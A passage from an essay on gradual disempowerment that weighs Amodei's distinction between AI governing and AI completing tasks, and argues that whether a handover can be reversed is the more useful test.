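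People who favour handing over decisions to AI worry first about the harm human error does, and they have a strong case in any field where we can count the deaths it causes. Their critics worry first about human agency, which is the concern behind gradual disempowerment. Amodei accepts both concerns and tries to separate them by distinguishing governing from completing a task.

The line is clear for a coup or an AI that issues decrees, but much less so in a slow transition. Approving loans, choosing which tax returns to audit, drafting regulations and summarising the objections to them for a minister are all tasks. An AI could do each of these better than the official it replaced, and each handover might pass Amodei's test. After enough handovers, the minister would still sign everything but might no longer be able to tell a good regulation from a bad one. Castro quotes the historian Yuval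 Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

It may be more useful to ask whether people could reverse any single handover. A hospital that lets AI read its scans can go back to human radiologists while it still trains some, and for a few years after it stops. The same issue arises on a small scale with AI representatives, since a person who can't dismiss an adviser and manage without it has given up some control rather than just delegated a task. Neither Amodei nor his rivals have said how many of these handovers a society should be able to reverse, or who would pay to maintain the human skills this requires.
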